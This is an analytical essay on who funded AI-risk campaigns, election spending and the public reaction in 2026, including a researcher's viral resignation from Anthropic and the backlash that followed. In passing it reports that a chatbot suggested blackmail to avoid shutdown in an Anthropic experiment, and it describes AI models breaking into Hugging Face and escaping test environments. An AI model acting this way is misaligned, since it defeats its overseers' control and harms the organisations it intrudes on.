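Weiss-Blatt, whose totals Sacks relied on, concludes that years of warnings about human extinction failed to resonate with the public. She bases this on a study of which AI risks would move people to act, covered in an issue of her newsletter listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*. If she is right, the donors got little for their money, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the money turned Americans against AI. Both can be true only if the campaigns made people more suspicious of AI in general without making them fear extinction.

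## Campaigns aimed at the public and at elections

For most of its history, the AI safety movement deliberately avoided the public. Transformer reports that people in the field believed a small, very smart group could solve the problem, and feared that too much attention would start a race to build superintelligence. That fear had some basis, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. People in the field could also talk directly to researchers, executives and officials, so explaining AI to voters seemed a poor use of time.

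The shift toward persuading the public came mostly in 2025 and early 2026. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute started a fund for online creators, and Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two had treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades, but in February 2026 they received Senator Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices in Berkeley.

People in the movement give several reasons for the change. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and started the research group Palisade, decided that there was plenty of research on how AI could escape human control but too few people who could explain it. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, saw a "massive awareness gap" between insiders and the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* also describes a surge of public discontent with AI companies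 in both parties, which gave the movement an opening. So at least some of the influence ran from the public to the campaigners, the reverse of what Sacks alleges.

Some insiders think the turn was a mistake. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a popular movement will take up everyone's complaints about AI and stop campaigning about extinction, because data centres and child safety attract more support. He also thinks a popular movement could damage the credibility of the experts, which he considers the existing movement's best asset. Alex McCoy of Humans First answers that Congress will deal with AI anyway and will listen to whichever organised groups turn up.

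### Volunteers and protesters

Volunteers had turned to the public earlier. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI until people know how to make it safe. It organises protests and lobbying, and runs a chat server that anyone can join. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

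Protest groups draw small crowds. In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, mostly men and nearly all white. Transformer suggested that turnout was low partly because the protest made a hedged demand, that companies commit to pausing if all the others do too. Protest groups also got very little of the large donors' money, since only a small share went to advocacy and they received at most part of that.

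The protesters and the donors had diverged in other ways. Two of the donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, the company the protesters were protesting against. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement, and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted those words.

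But the split isn't complete. Soares spoke at the March protest alongside Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch. The protest's organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had been through a fellowship for people who make videos about AI safety.

In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's chat server over a couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. People on Reddit and Instagram, many posting under their full names, joked about the attack or cheered it. Their reactions suggest that hostility to AI executives was common among people with no connection to the movement.

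### How a paid video comes about

A campaign group can reach a large audience quickly by paying a creator who already has one. They agree on a brief and a fee, and the creator makes the video. These deals vary a lot in how much the sponsor controls and what viewers learn about the arrangement.

AI safety groups mostly approach science educators and people who already post about AI. The industry-backed group Build American AI had its campaign pitched to lifestyle influencers with left-leaning followers in April 2026 by the marketing agency SM4, according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article critical of the industry.

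The briefs also differ in how much freedom they give creators. The Frame Fellowship, which Trazzi attended, requires experienced creators to devote 60% of their output for eight weeks to AI's effects on society, and they can meet that requirement with videos about lost jobs that never mention extinction. Build American AI's brief was much tighter and included sample scripts about China taking American jobs, one of which ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

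Build American AI offered $5,000 per video. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, a small sum compared with the $665 million gift it received.

Hank Green, who presents the science channel SciShow, made an episode about AI risk sponsored by ControlAI. He told the Inquirer that he wants his viewers to hear a variety of views on AI, and that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so ControlAI evidently didn't require a presenter who shared its view. Like the Tarbell Center's grants to journalists, a sponsorship can change what people hear about even when the sponsor doesn't dictate the conclusions.

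Groups pay for collaborations because these can draw far more views than the groups' own channels. According to ControlAI's figures, by April 2026 the SciShow episode had drawn 1.8 million views and another paid collaboration 1.6 million, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel had drawn about 8,000 combined.

A view shows only that a video, started by a person or by autoplay, ran long enough for the platform to count it, and one person can produce several views. The gap between 8,000 and 1.6 million therefore mostly reflects the size of the creator's existing audience. Suppose the 1.6 million views came from a million people, half of whom watched most of the video. If 60% of that half were already worried about AI, 200,000 people were left to persuade, and if the video persuaded 2% of them, it changed 4,000 minds. At the same rates, ControlAI's own channel would have changed 20 minds.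 The 2% is invented, and finding the real figure would take an experiment.

View counts also depend heavily on how a video is presented. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

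### Books, films and issue advertising

Payment, disclosure and reach are different for books. A commercial publisher published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and readers paid for their copies. Donors had supported its authors' institute for years, so they helped pay for the argument, even if not for the printing. The authors' names are on the cover, and the title leaves little doubt about what they want. A sale is also better evidence of interest than a view, because it costs money and a book takes hours to read.

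*The AI Doc*, a documentary about the danger from AI, also had a commercial distributor. Its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026, though that is weak evidence of how many people saw the film. Ladish features prominently in the trailer, appeared in a viral video with Sanders, and taught creators at the Frame Fellowship's closing event. Someone who comes across all three might think they had heard from three sources, and in Centola and Macy's model, hearing a strange claim from several sources is what makes it believable.

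Issue advertisements promote a policy without telling people how to vote. In the United States, non-profits known as 501(c)(4) groups can run them without naming their donors, so viewers usually can't find out who paid. Leading the Future set up Build American AI as a 501(c)(4). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the new group would promote federal regulation of AI in place of state laws. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) on the other side, ran ads saying that New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking viewers to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". This can count as educating the public, although it looks a lot like campaigning.

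### Who paid for the 2026 elections

Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. They have to name their donors, but a donor can be a 501(c)(4) group that doesn't name its own. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs on candidates for Congress up to November 6. The industry side spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million. Reports covering the last weeks of the campaign weren't due until December 3, so both totals may be slightly low.

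| Group | Money | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (industry) | $25 million each from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Names its donors |
| Build American AI (industry) | Leading the Future, and probably others | Need not name donors |
| Innovation Council Action (industry) | Announced a $100 million campaign | Need not name donors |
| Public First Action (safety) | $40 million from Anthropic, and at least $60 million from others | Need not name donors, but Anthropic announced its gifts |
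| Guardrails Alliance (pro-regulation) | $11.7 million, with AI workers and teachers' unions among the donors | Names donors to its super PAC only |

The regulation side therefore outspent the industry on candidates, which few people expected. In April Transformer had called Public First Action "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". Leading the Future had much more money available, but how much more is unclear. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, puts its funding at $125 million, while the three gifts in the table total $75 million. Some of the higher totals include promised gifts, at least one of which was never made. According to Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

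Leading the Future names its donors but has been less open about where their money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the super PAC sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog says this breaks disclosure rules. Innovation Council Action, a pro-Trump group, may not have spent much. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no federal election spending by the group. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) revealed after the election that the group's directors include executives at David Sacks's venture capital firm.

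It is unclear who funds the safety side's election campaigns. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and news outlets assumed for two months that the money would pay for election ads, until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden this. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift broke the ban on political contributions by government contractors. The confusion probably helped Public First Action, because politicians thought a very rich company was funding its campaigns. Anthropic (2026) stated the restriction openly when it gave another $20 million in July.

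According to the filings Koltai examined, Public First Action nevertheless passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. Somebody else supplied that money, and voters don't know who. Publicly named donors gave much less. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to one of the super PACs, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that staff of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the same super PAC more than $2 million.

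A gift restricted to public education can still increase a group's election spending. Suppose a 501(c)(4) has $30 million that it may use freely. Because politics can't be its main activity, it can spend at most about $14 million on elections. If a company then gives it $40 million for public education only, the group has $70 million in total. It can now spend all of its original $30 million on elections, more than double the earlier limit, and still keep election spending under half of its total.

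Some donors gave to the safety side in response to the industry's spending. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving after he saw what Leading the Future was doing. He feared that politicians would stay silent if a rich opponent could punish them for speaking.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds Anthropic's gifts to those of OpenAI's leaders and investors, and concludes that a tiny group with a stake in AI gave over $180 million to political groups. Combining the gifts is reasonable if the worry is corporate power, but less useful for working out who paid to spread concern about catastrophe, because most of the money came from people trying to calm that concern.

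### What the money bought

The election ads can't have done much to spread fear of AI, because many of them didn't mention it. Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded an ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's super PACs also supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Both networks were using whatever message worked locally to try to elect politicians who would be grateful to them, or to frighten hostile ones.

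The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had helped write one of the first state laws on AI safety. According to an analysis cited in *The Influence Machine*, Leading the Future wanted to "make an example" of him. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him, partly on ads attacking his former job at the software company Palantir, whose co-founder was one of the network's backers. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, or 42% of what they spent on primaries that year.

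Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting a friendlier representative. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If he is right, the industry's money helped its opponents set the agenda, although a losing candidate has reason to interpret the result favorably.

By the November general election, the industry had become cautious. Sledge calculated just before the vote that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive races and lost all of them. The largest was the South Carolina Senate race, where its network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's wins came almost entirely in safe seats.

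Political groups advertise such wins, so their success rates deserve suspicion. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) breaks down the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake's reported success rate was about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

The same suspicion should apply to the other side. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two groups that wanted to make AI money a political liability, went "11 for 11" against the candidates they opposed. But that count includes Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because he is on both groups' lists, so only ten candidates lost. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The national swing helps explain every defeat except that of the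 tenth candidate, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from California.

Public First's results are more informative because it backed both parties on the same issue, and party predicts those results much better than AI money does. Gage names four Democrats it backed who won and five Republicans it backed, four of whom lost. The fifth, Pete Ricketts in Nebraska, won after cryptocurrency groups had spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent. In Florida's 25th district, the industry backed the Democrat and Public First backed the Republican, and the Democrat won.

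The money may still have had an effect. It might have raised a losing candidate's vote share from 44% to 47%, for example. A fair test would compare each candidate's vote share with the share in similar districts where no AI group spent money. Even then, the districts would differ from the start, because the groups choose races they think they can influence.

Voters cared about AI in some form. In an exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, though Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more people said the same of corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Local voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Democrats in over 130 races had run ads against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election*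 (Merchant, 2026). Electricity bills and noise probably mattered more than catastrophic AI risk in many of these votes.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, that the industry's groups had little success, and that safety groups did well. Hashim writes for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the last judgement comes from a source sympathetic to the safety groups, and it leaves out the losing Republicans whom Public First backed. The more important claim is that members of Congress will now be less afraid of the industry. Earlier in the year, some were reportedly advised not to support AI safety because of what was happening to Bores. If legislators had been hiding their views, as people do in Kuran's model, Leading the Future's losses could lead more of them to state those views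 openly without changing anyone's mind.

### Three cases of possible astroturfing

Each side accuses the other of faking public support in the elections and in the online backlash of September 2026. Paid activity is astroturfing only if it poses as spontaneous support from ordinary people, so a hidden payment alone doesn't qualify.

Of these campaigns, Build American AI's influencer offer comes closest to astroturfing. The agency approached lifestyle creators with left-leaning audiences and passed on sample scripts, and the campaign didn't disclose its funding. Viewers would have taken the resulting posts for the creators' own opinions. If a creator posted one of these scripts without saying who had paid, that was astroturfing in the full sense. *The Influence Machine* describes the offer but doesn't say how many creators accepted it.

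**The Wire by Acutus**, a website with no named editors or owners, published 94 articles starting in late December 2025. Johnston, the safety advocate who later studied the September backlash, found that a detection tool flagged 69% of them as entirely machine-written. The site also sent interview requests under invented reporters' names, including one to a lawyer at Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. Johnston traced the operation to consulting firms connected to Leading the Future's network, but that connection doesn't prove the network ordered it. Because the site posed as a newspaper rather than a group of citizens, "fake news outlet" describes it better than "astroturfing".

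**Public First Action's payment to Latino Victory Fund** is the case from the safety side. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reports that Public First Action gave the fund $2 million to help Manny Rutinel, a Democrat running for Congress in Colorado. The fund spent half of it on ads for Rutinel and half against his opponent, Shannon Bird. Latino Victory Fund is a real organisation and voters could see that its ads were political, so this too falls outside the strict definition. But voters would naturally have assumed that a Latino group was spending its own supporters' money. Neither group announced the payment before Rutinel won the primary, and the fund didn't have to report it until the following month.

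## The resignation that made AI extinction front-page news in September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher with fewer than 100 followers on X, announced that he had left Anthropic because AI companies were risking everyone's lives. His post drew about 173 million views, far more than any earlier resignation over AI safety. ControlAI's most successful sponsored video drew 1.8 million, though the two counts aren't really equivalent because X counts a view whenever a post appears on somebody's screen.

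Sacks suggested that someone had orchestrated it. Many people in the AI safety movement thought AI researchers were finally saying in public what they had long said in private. Parts of both accounts can be tested, because much of the argument took place on X, where posts are timestamped to the minute.

### From the first post to 173 million views

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code before anyone tunes it for particular tasks. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), which condenses a Wall Street Journal profile, he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and won a silver medal for Britain at the 2016 International Mathematical Olympiad. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026.

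Two months later OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic soon reported similar incidents of its own. In late August METR, which tests new models, reported that the Hugging Face episode was worse than people had first understood. Coxon took his worries to his bosses and thought about moving to safety work, but decided that even that work would make him complicit in the race. Kokotajlo, who had known him at OpenAI, encouraged him to leave during a walk through the Berkeley campus.

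Most of the times below come from two sources. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the main posts with their time stamps, and *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), pieces together the press coverage. All times are Pacific.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 September, about 4:46 p.m. | The Wall Street Journal publishes an exclusive story that quotes Coxon |
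| 5:04 p.m. | Coxon publishes the first of seven posts |
| By about 5:19 p.m. | Three accounts that cover AI policy have shared it with comments |
| 6:27 p.m. | Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, writes that Coxon is right |
| 9 September | The first post passes 115 million views, and Coxon starts giving interviews |
| 10 September | Politico reports that Senator Ted Cruz finds the warning "scary as hell" |
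| 12 September | Amodei publishes an essay on slowing AI development, and Altman and Musk agree within hours |
| 13 September | The post reaches 169 million views |
| 25 September | The post stands at 173 million views |

About two-thirds of the views had come by the end of the first full day, and 98% within five days. Coxon had so few followers that the newspaper story and the larger accounts that shared his post must have supplied nearly all of the first readers.

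In the thread, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives speak more mildly to the press than in private. He thought the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon also urged other researchers at the companies to demand different conditions.

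Hubinger replied 83 minutes after the first post. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Osterhout's copy of this reply shows 42.3 million views. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more worried.

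Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a terrible gaffe or calculated marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Marketing seems less likely, because a company preparing to sell shares has little to gain when its own head of alignment science announces that it doesn't know how to control the product it is trying to build. According to paddo, Anthropic's official statement was a standard line about the strength of its safeguards.

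Politicians reacted within about two days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to pause AI development, which he had begun before the thread. Cruz was frightened but didn't want a pause, because China wouldn't pause. If there were going to be killer robots, he said, "I'd rather they be American killer robots". So neither senator had changed his position on what to do, though the thread gave them a reason to talk about it that week.

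Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In an essay the day before, Amodei had raised the same fears about AI that improves itself, but rejected a halt to training or technical progress. Paddo's conclusion that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis but rejected his remedy seems right. By 17 September the Journal was calling Coxon "the Face of AI Safety" in the headline of its profile, *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

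### Why earlier warnings spread so much less

Lichtenberg counts at least four notable resignations or joint statements over AI safety between 2023 and Coxon's thread. Two were also announcements on X by people leaving a leading company, so they are the closest comparisons.

| | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
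| Work | Safety | Safeguards research | Pretraining |
| Warning | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | The companies are "gambling with our lives" |
| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | About 173 million in 17 days |

Other reports put the total views of Sharma's post as high as 7 million. That probably doesn't conflict with Lichtenberg's figure of one million, which covers only the first 48 hours. In its first two days, Coxon's post had over 100 times as many views as Sharma's had in the same time. Even if Sharma's post eventually reached 7 million, Coxon's total was about 25 times as large, and it was about 28 times as large as Leike's.

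Leike's post differed from Coxon's in ways that probably mattered, though Lichtenberg calls the two nearly identical. Leike complained about a company's priorities. Sharma's phrase could refer to almost anything, and he left to study poetry. Coxon wrote that the technology could kill everybody, gave a date, and accused two famous companies by name. Someone new to the subject could understand his warning without knowing what a safety team does.

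Coxon also had a different background from Leike and Sharma, who had worked on making AI safe and so could be expected to worry about it. He had spent three years helping to make models more capable. Will DePue, a former colleague, described him to the Journal as a "normal researcher" who had never been one of the loudest critics. A warning from someone like that is more surprising, and possibly more persuasive for that reason.

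Paddo gives most of the credit to Coxon's colleagues. When other researchers resigned, the companies' staff mostly stayed silent, but this time Hubinger and Marks confirmed the story while still employed at Anthropic. That made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a crank. This explains well why the story lasted, but it may not explain as well how it began, because Hubinger's post came 83 minutes after Coxon's. Hourly view counts would help show whether the thread was already growing at an extraordinary rate by 6:27 p.m. If it was, Hubinger's post added attention to a story that was already spreading.

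Coxon told Wired that it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the recent cases of AI models escaping from their test environments (Pearl, 2026, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*). A company's AI breaking into another company was still hypothetical when Leike resigned, but it had happened by September 2026, and Marks cited the break-ins in his own thread.

Lichtenberg emphasises anger about data centres. Three trackers found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. In the first three months of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought it was not a good thing to build data centres rapidly, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. People who already resented AI companies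 may have been more willing to believe the worst about them.

The employees' letter of July 2026 helps test these explanations. It came out after opinion had turned on data centres and soon after the Hugging Face disclosure. More than 1,100 people signed it, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. It made news but drew a far smaller reaction than Coxon did, so public anger and an alarming incident were not enough, even with eminent support. The letter didn't spell out the threat to human survival, as Coxon did in plain words, and it had no central figure whom a television programme could invite. These two differences look more important in this comparison than when Coxon is compared only with Leike.

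Luck may also have helped, as it does in Granovetter's riots. If each of the five warnings since 2023 had a 10% chance of spreading this widely, there was a 41% chance that at least one would. Conditions had changed by September, so the five chances were surely not equal. But if Sharma's post had spread this widely instead, people might never have noticed some of the things they now use to explain Coxon's success.

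### The evidence that somebody planned it

Some of it was certainly planned. Coxon gave the Journal the story before he posted, and the newspaper published 18 minutes before he did. Paddo reads this as an ordinary press embargo, in which a reporter gets the news early and agrees on when to publish it. Kokotajlo encouraged the resignation and was among the first to amplify it. He appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world, that same day.

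Goertzel traces Coxon's ties to effective altruism back several years. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London residence and "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center's reading of tax filings, he received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is now "online gossip", because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. He also notes that 80,000 Hours, the career organisation, had for years advised people to take jobs at the leading AI companies and change them from within.

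Goertzel concludes that Coxon was a committed believer who entered the industry and then chose his moment to resign, rather than a programmer frightened by his own work. The claim that he was already a believer holds up fairly well. He had read Bostrom as a schoolboy and lived among London's rationalists before he trained a large model, as the Journal's profile describes. Goertzel offers too little evidence that he planned his exit. Someone who joined OpenAI to restrain it would be unlikely to spend three years making its models stronger. Coxon also says he wasn't much alarmed when members of OpenAI's safety team left, because he assumed governments would step in when necessary. He may have worried about AI for ten years and become frightened only in the last few months.

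The scholarship is also unlikely to have been a bribe, because Coxon received it four years before he resigned and before he had worked for any AI company. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. If the scholarship amount is right, it was worth a small fraction of that.

Pirate Wires, a technology news site, made a more serious allegation on 24 September. Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation, but the site reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent people in AI safety, was booking his interviews. One source "who had direct knowledge" said the firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, copied the site's announcement of the story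 to a conservative forum. On 25 September, Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, presented the story as proof that Coxon's denial was false.

The announcement cites unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than an invoice or an email. It also combines two claims with very different implications. Coxon might well have asked a friend's publicist to handle interview requests after the news broke. If DEY. became involved that way, the firm managed attention that already existed, and his denial could even have been true when he made it. The claim about Soares is more important because, if the firm booked those interviews before 8 September with the resignation in mind, people in the movement had planned a publicity campaign around it, and "no outside organisation" was at best misleading.

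The announcement also omits who, if anyone, paid the firm. It could have been a donor, an advocacy group or Coxon himself, and each would have different implications. Even with a hidden publicist, the thread wouldn't be astroturfing in the strict sense, because Coxon was a real employee writing under his own name about a job he had left, and he didn't pretend to be many people. But if he concealed professional help while asking the public to trust his candour, that would be a fair reason to trust him less.

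### How much the planning explains

Axios' *Scoop* reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Some critics had said he spent only six weeks at the company, but his own figure of four months fits the other dates better, since he moved in May and shares vest only after six months. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, suspects that the false claims about his time there came from an inaccurate profile written by AI. He also found no real evidence for a widely shared thread that called Coxon a Democratic operative. Marcus thinks extinction by 2030 is a fantasy, so his only reason to defend Coxon on this point was that the attacks were wrong.

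The lost shares are good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, but not that he acted alone, since a sincere person can give an exclusive to a newspaper and hire a publicist. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he hadn't given up his whole financial interest in the industry. This doesn't suggest an obvious motive, because he attacked both companies and his proposed ban would hurt both.

His colleagues' support is evidence for his claim about what people at Anthropic believe. As Marcus points out, it is much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone, because Coxon and Hubinger can report on the mood inside a company far more reliably than they can predict what will happen by the end of the decade. Not all the supporters were independent of Coxon, since Joe Benton, who called his account "broadly accurate", had been in the same British mathematics team. Lichtenberg describes Benton as an Anthropic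 safety researcher, but according to the later account based on the Journal's profile, he left in August with a public warning of his own. If that is right, only Hubinger and Marks were risking their jobs at Anthropic by agreeing with Coxon.

*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) gives the most convincing overall account. Lambert, an AI researcher who considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, thinks Coxon acted in good faith and calls the publicity "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. Lambert suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups about his plans shortly beforehand and asked them to share the posts, which is a normal request. Lambert finds it decisive that nobody involved expected the thread to spread so far.

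Lambert can't know that for certain, and the claim about group chats is a guess. Coxon told the Journal that the reaction exceeded anything he had prepared for, but he would have reason to say so whether or not it was true. The movement's history is better evidence. Campaigners had been trying to get the public's attention for years, with more money and much better-known people. If an exclusive story and a few friendly accounts could reliably produce 173 million views, they would have done it long before. Planning explains how Coxon got his first readers with fewer than 100 followers, but not most of the difference between him and Leike.

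This fits the threshold model, in which a small push can set off a huge reaction if the crowd is ready. Lambert makes the same point by describing people who struck matches on damp ground for years until it dried out.

Mowshowitz, whom paddo quotes, called the week a preference cascade, meaning that people admitted a view they had been hiding once they saw others do so. That fits some of the employees. Two members of OpenAI's safety staff posted that they too thought the companies should slow down, which was easier after Hubinger had gone first. It fits senior people less well, since they had hardly hidden their concerns. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for slower development in a blog post two days before the thread. Amodei had told Axios the previous year that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Hinton and Musk had given their own figures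 too.

The main change in September was that more people had heard the warning. That is closer to Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade, in which a danger seems more real because people keep mentioning it. The day after the thread, somebody created a Wikipedia article about Coxon. The singer Sheryl Crow shared her alarm on Instagram, and CNN's Anderson Cooper soon asked Coxon whether the human species had five years left. All of them could draw attention to the claim without checking the argument, and Lichtenberg rightly warns that the thread's reach is no evidence that Coxon's claim is more credible than Hinton's was in 2023.

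### The backlash

Attacks on people who warn about AI also rose sharply after 8 September. Johnston studied the attacks in the newsletter Model Republic. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for tougher scrutiny of AI companies, so he was investigating his own opponents.

Johnston used AI tools to search X for keywords, collected over 10,000 posts and picked out dozens of accounts that were promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, but became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks METR probably became a target because of Amodei's essay, since Amodei had invited outside evaluators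 to watch what Anthropic was doing.

The most active accounts included several connected to Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and Alliance for the Future, an anti-regulation group that doesn't disclose its donors. Others belonged to the White House and to the All-In podcast, which has ties to both the White House and Innovation Council Action. But some of the heaviest posters had no known link to the industry. They included the technology commentator Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who posts as the "Health Ranger". On the left, Jim Stewartson dismissed the fears as hype that helps the companies.

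The study shows that people with a financial or political interest in unregulated AI took a large part in the backlash. It can't show how much of the backlash they caused, because Johnston chose accounts for their prominence in spreading the attacks. Suppose 2,000 accounts criticise AI safety and 40 of them have ties to the industry. Professionals post more often, so a search for the 60 most active accounts might find 30 of the 40. Half of the sample would have industry ties, compared with 2% of all critics. His charts also count only posts from the selected accounts.

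The sudden jump doesn't prove coordination either. Critics of effective altruism saw the same news on the same evening, and many would have responded without consulting anyone. The attacks also contradicted each other. Some accounts said the warnings served a left-wing or globalist agenda, while others said they would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. A centrally scripted campaign might have used one story, but a loose alliance of paid and unpaid people could easily produce several.

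Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published on 21 September, is a detailed version of the attack on METR. It describes a loop in which AI companies commission evaluations, evaluators report alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. Parts of that description are accurate, since donors do fund both AI safety research and reporting on it. But much of the article argues from association. It cites a 2021 proposal about Donald Trump's Facebook account by an adviser to an OpenAI programme, and the METR chief executive's support for open borders. Neither bears on whether OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, or whether METR described the incident correctly.

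The White House gave the backlash a much larger audience by reposting a message from a Pentagon account that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". At around the same time, Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX" and said that a capable president was all the protection the country needed. These posts can be explained without assuming that anyone paid for them, because the administration had promised fast AI development and had its own political reasons to resist the warning, even if companies were pressing for the same thing.

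### The same four questions for the warning and the backlash

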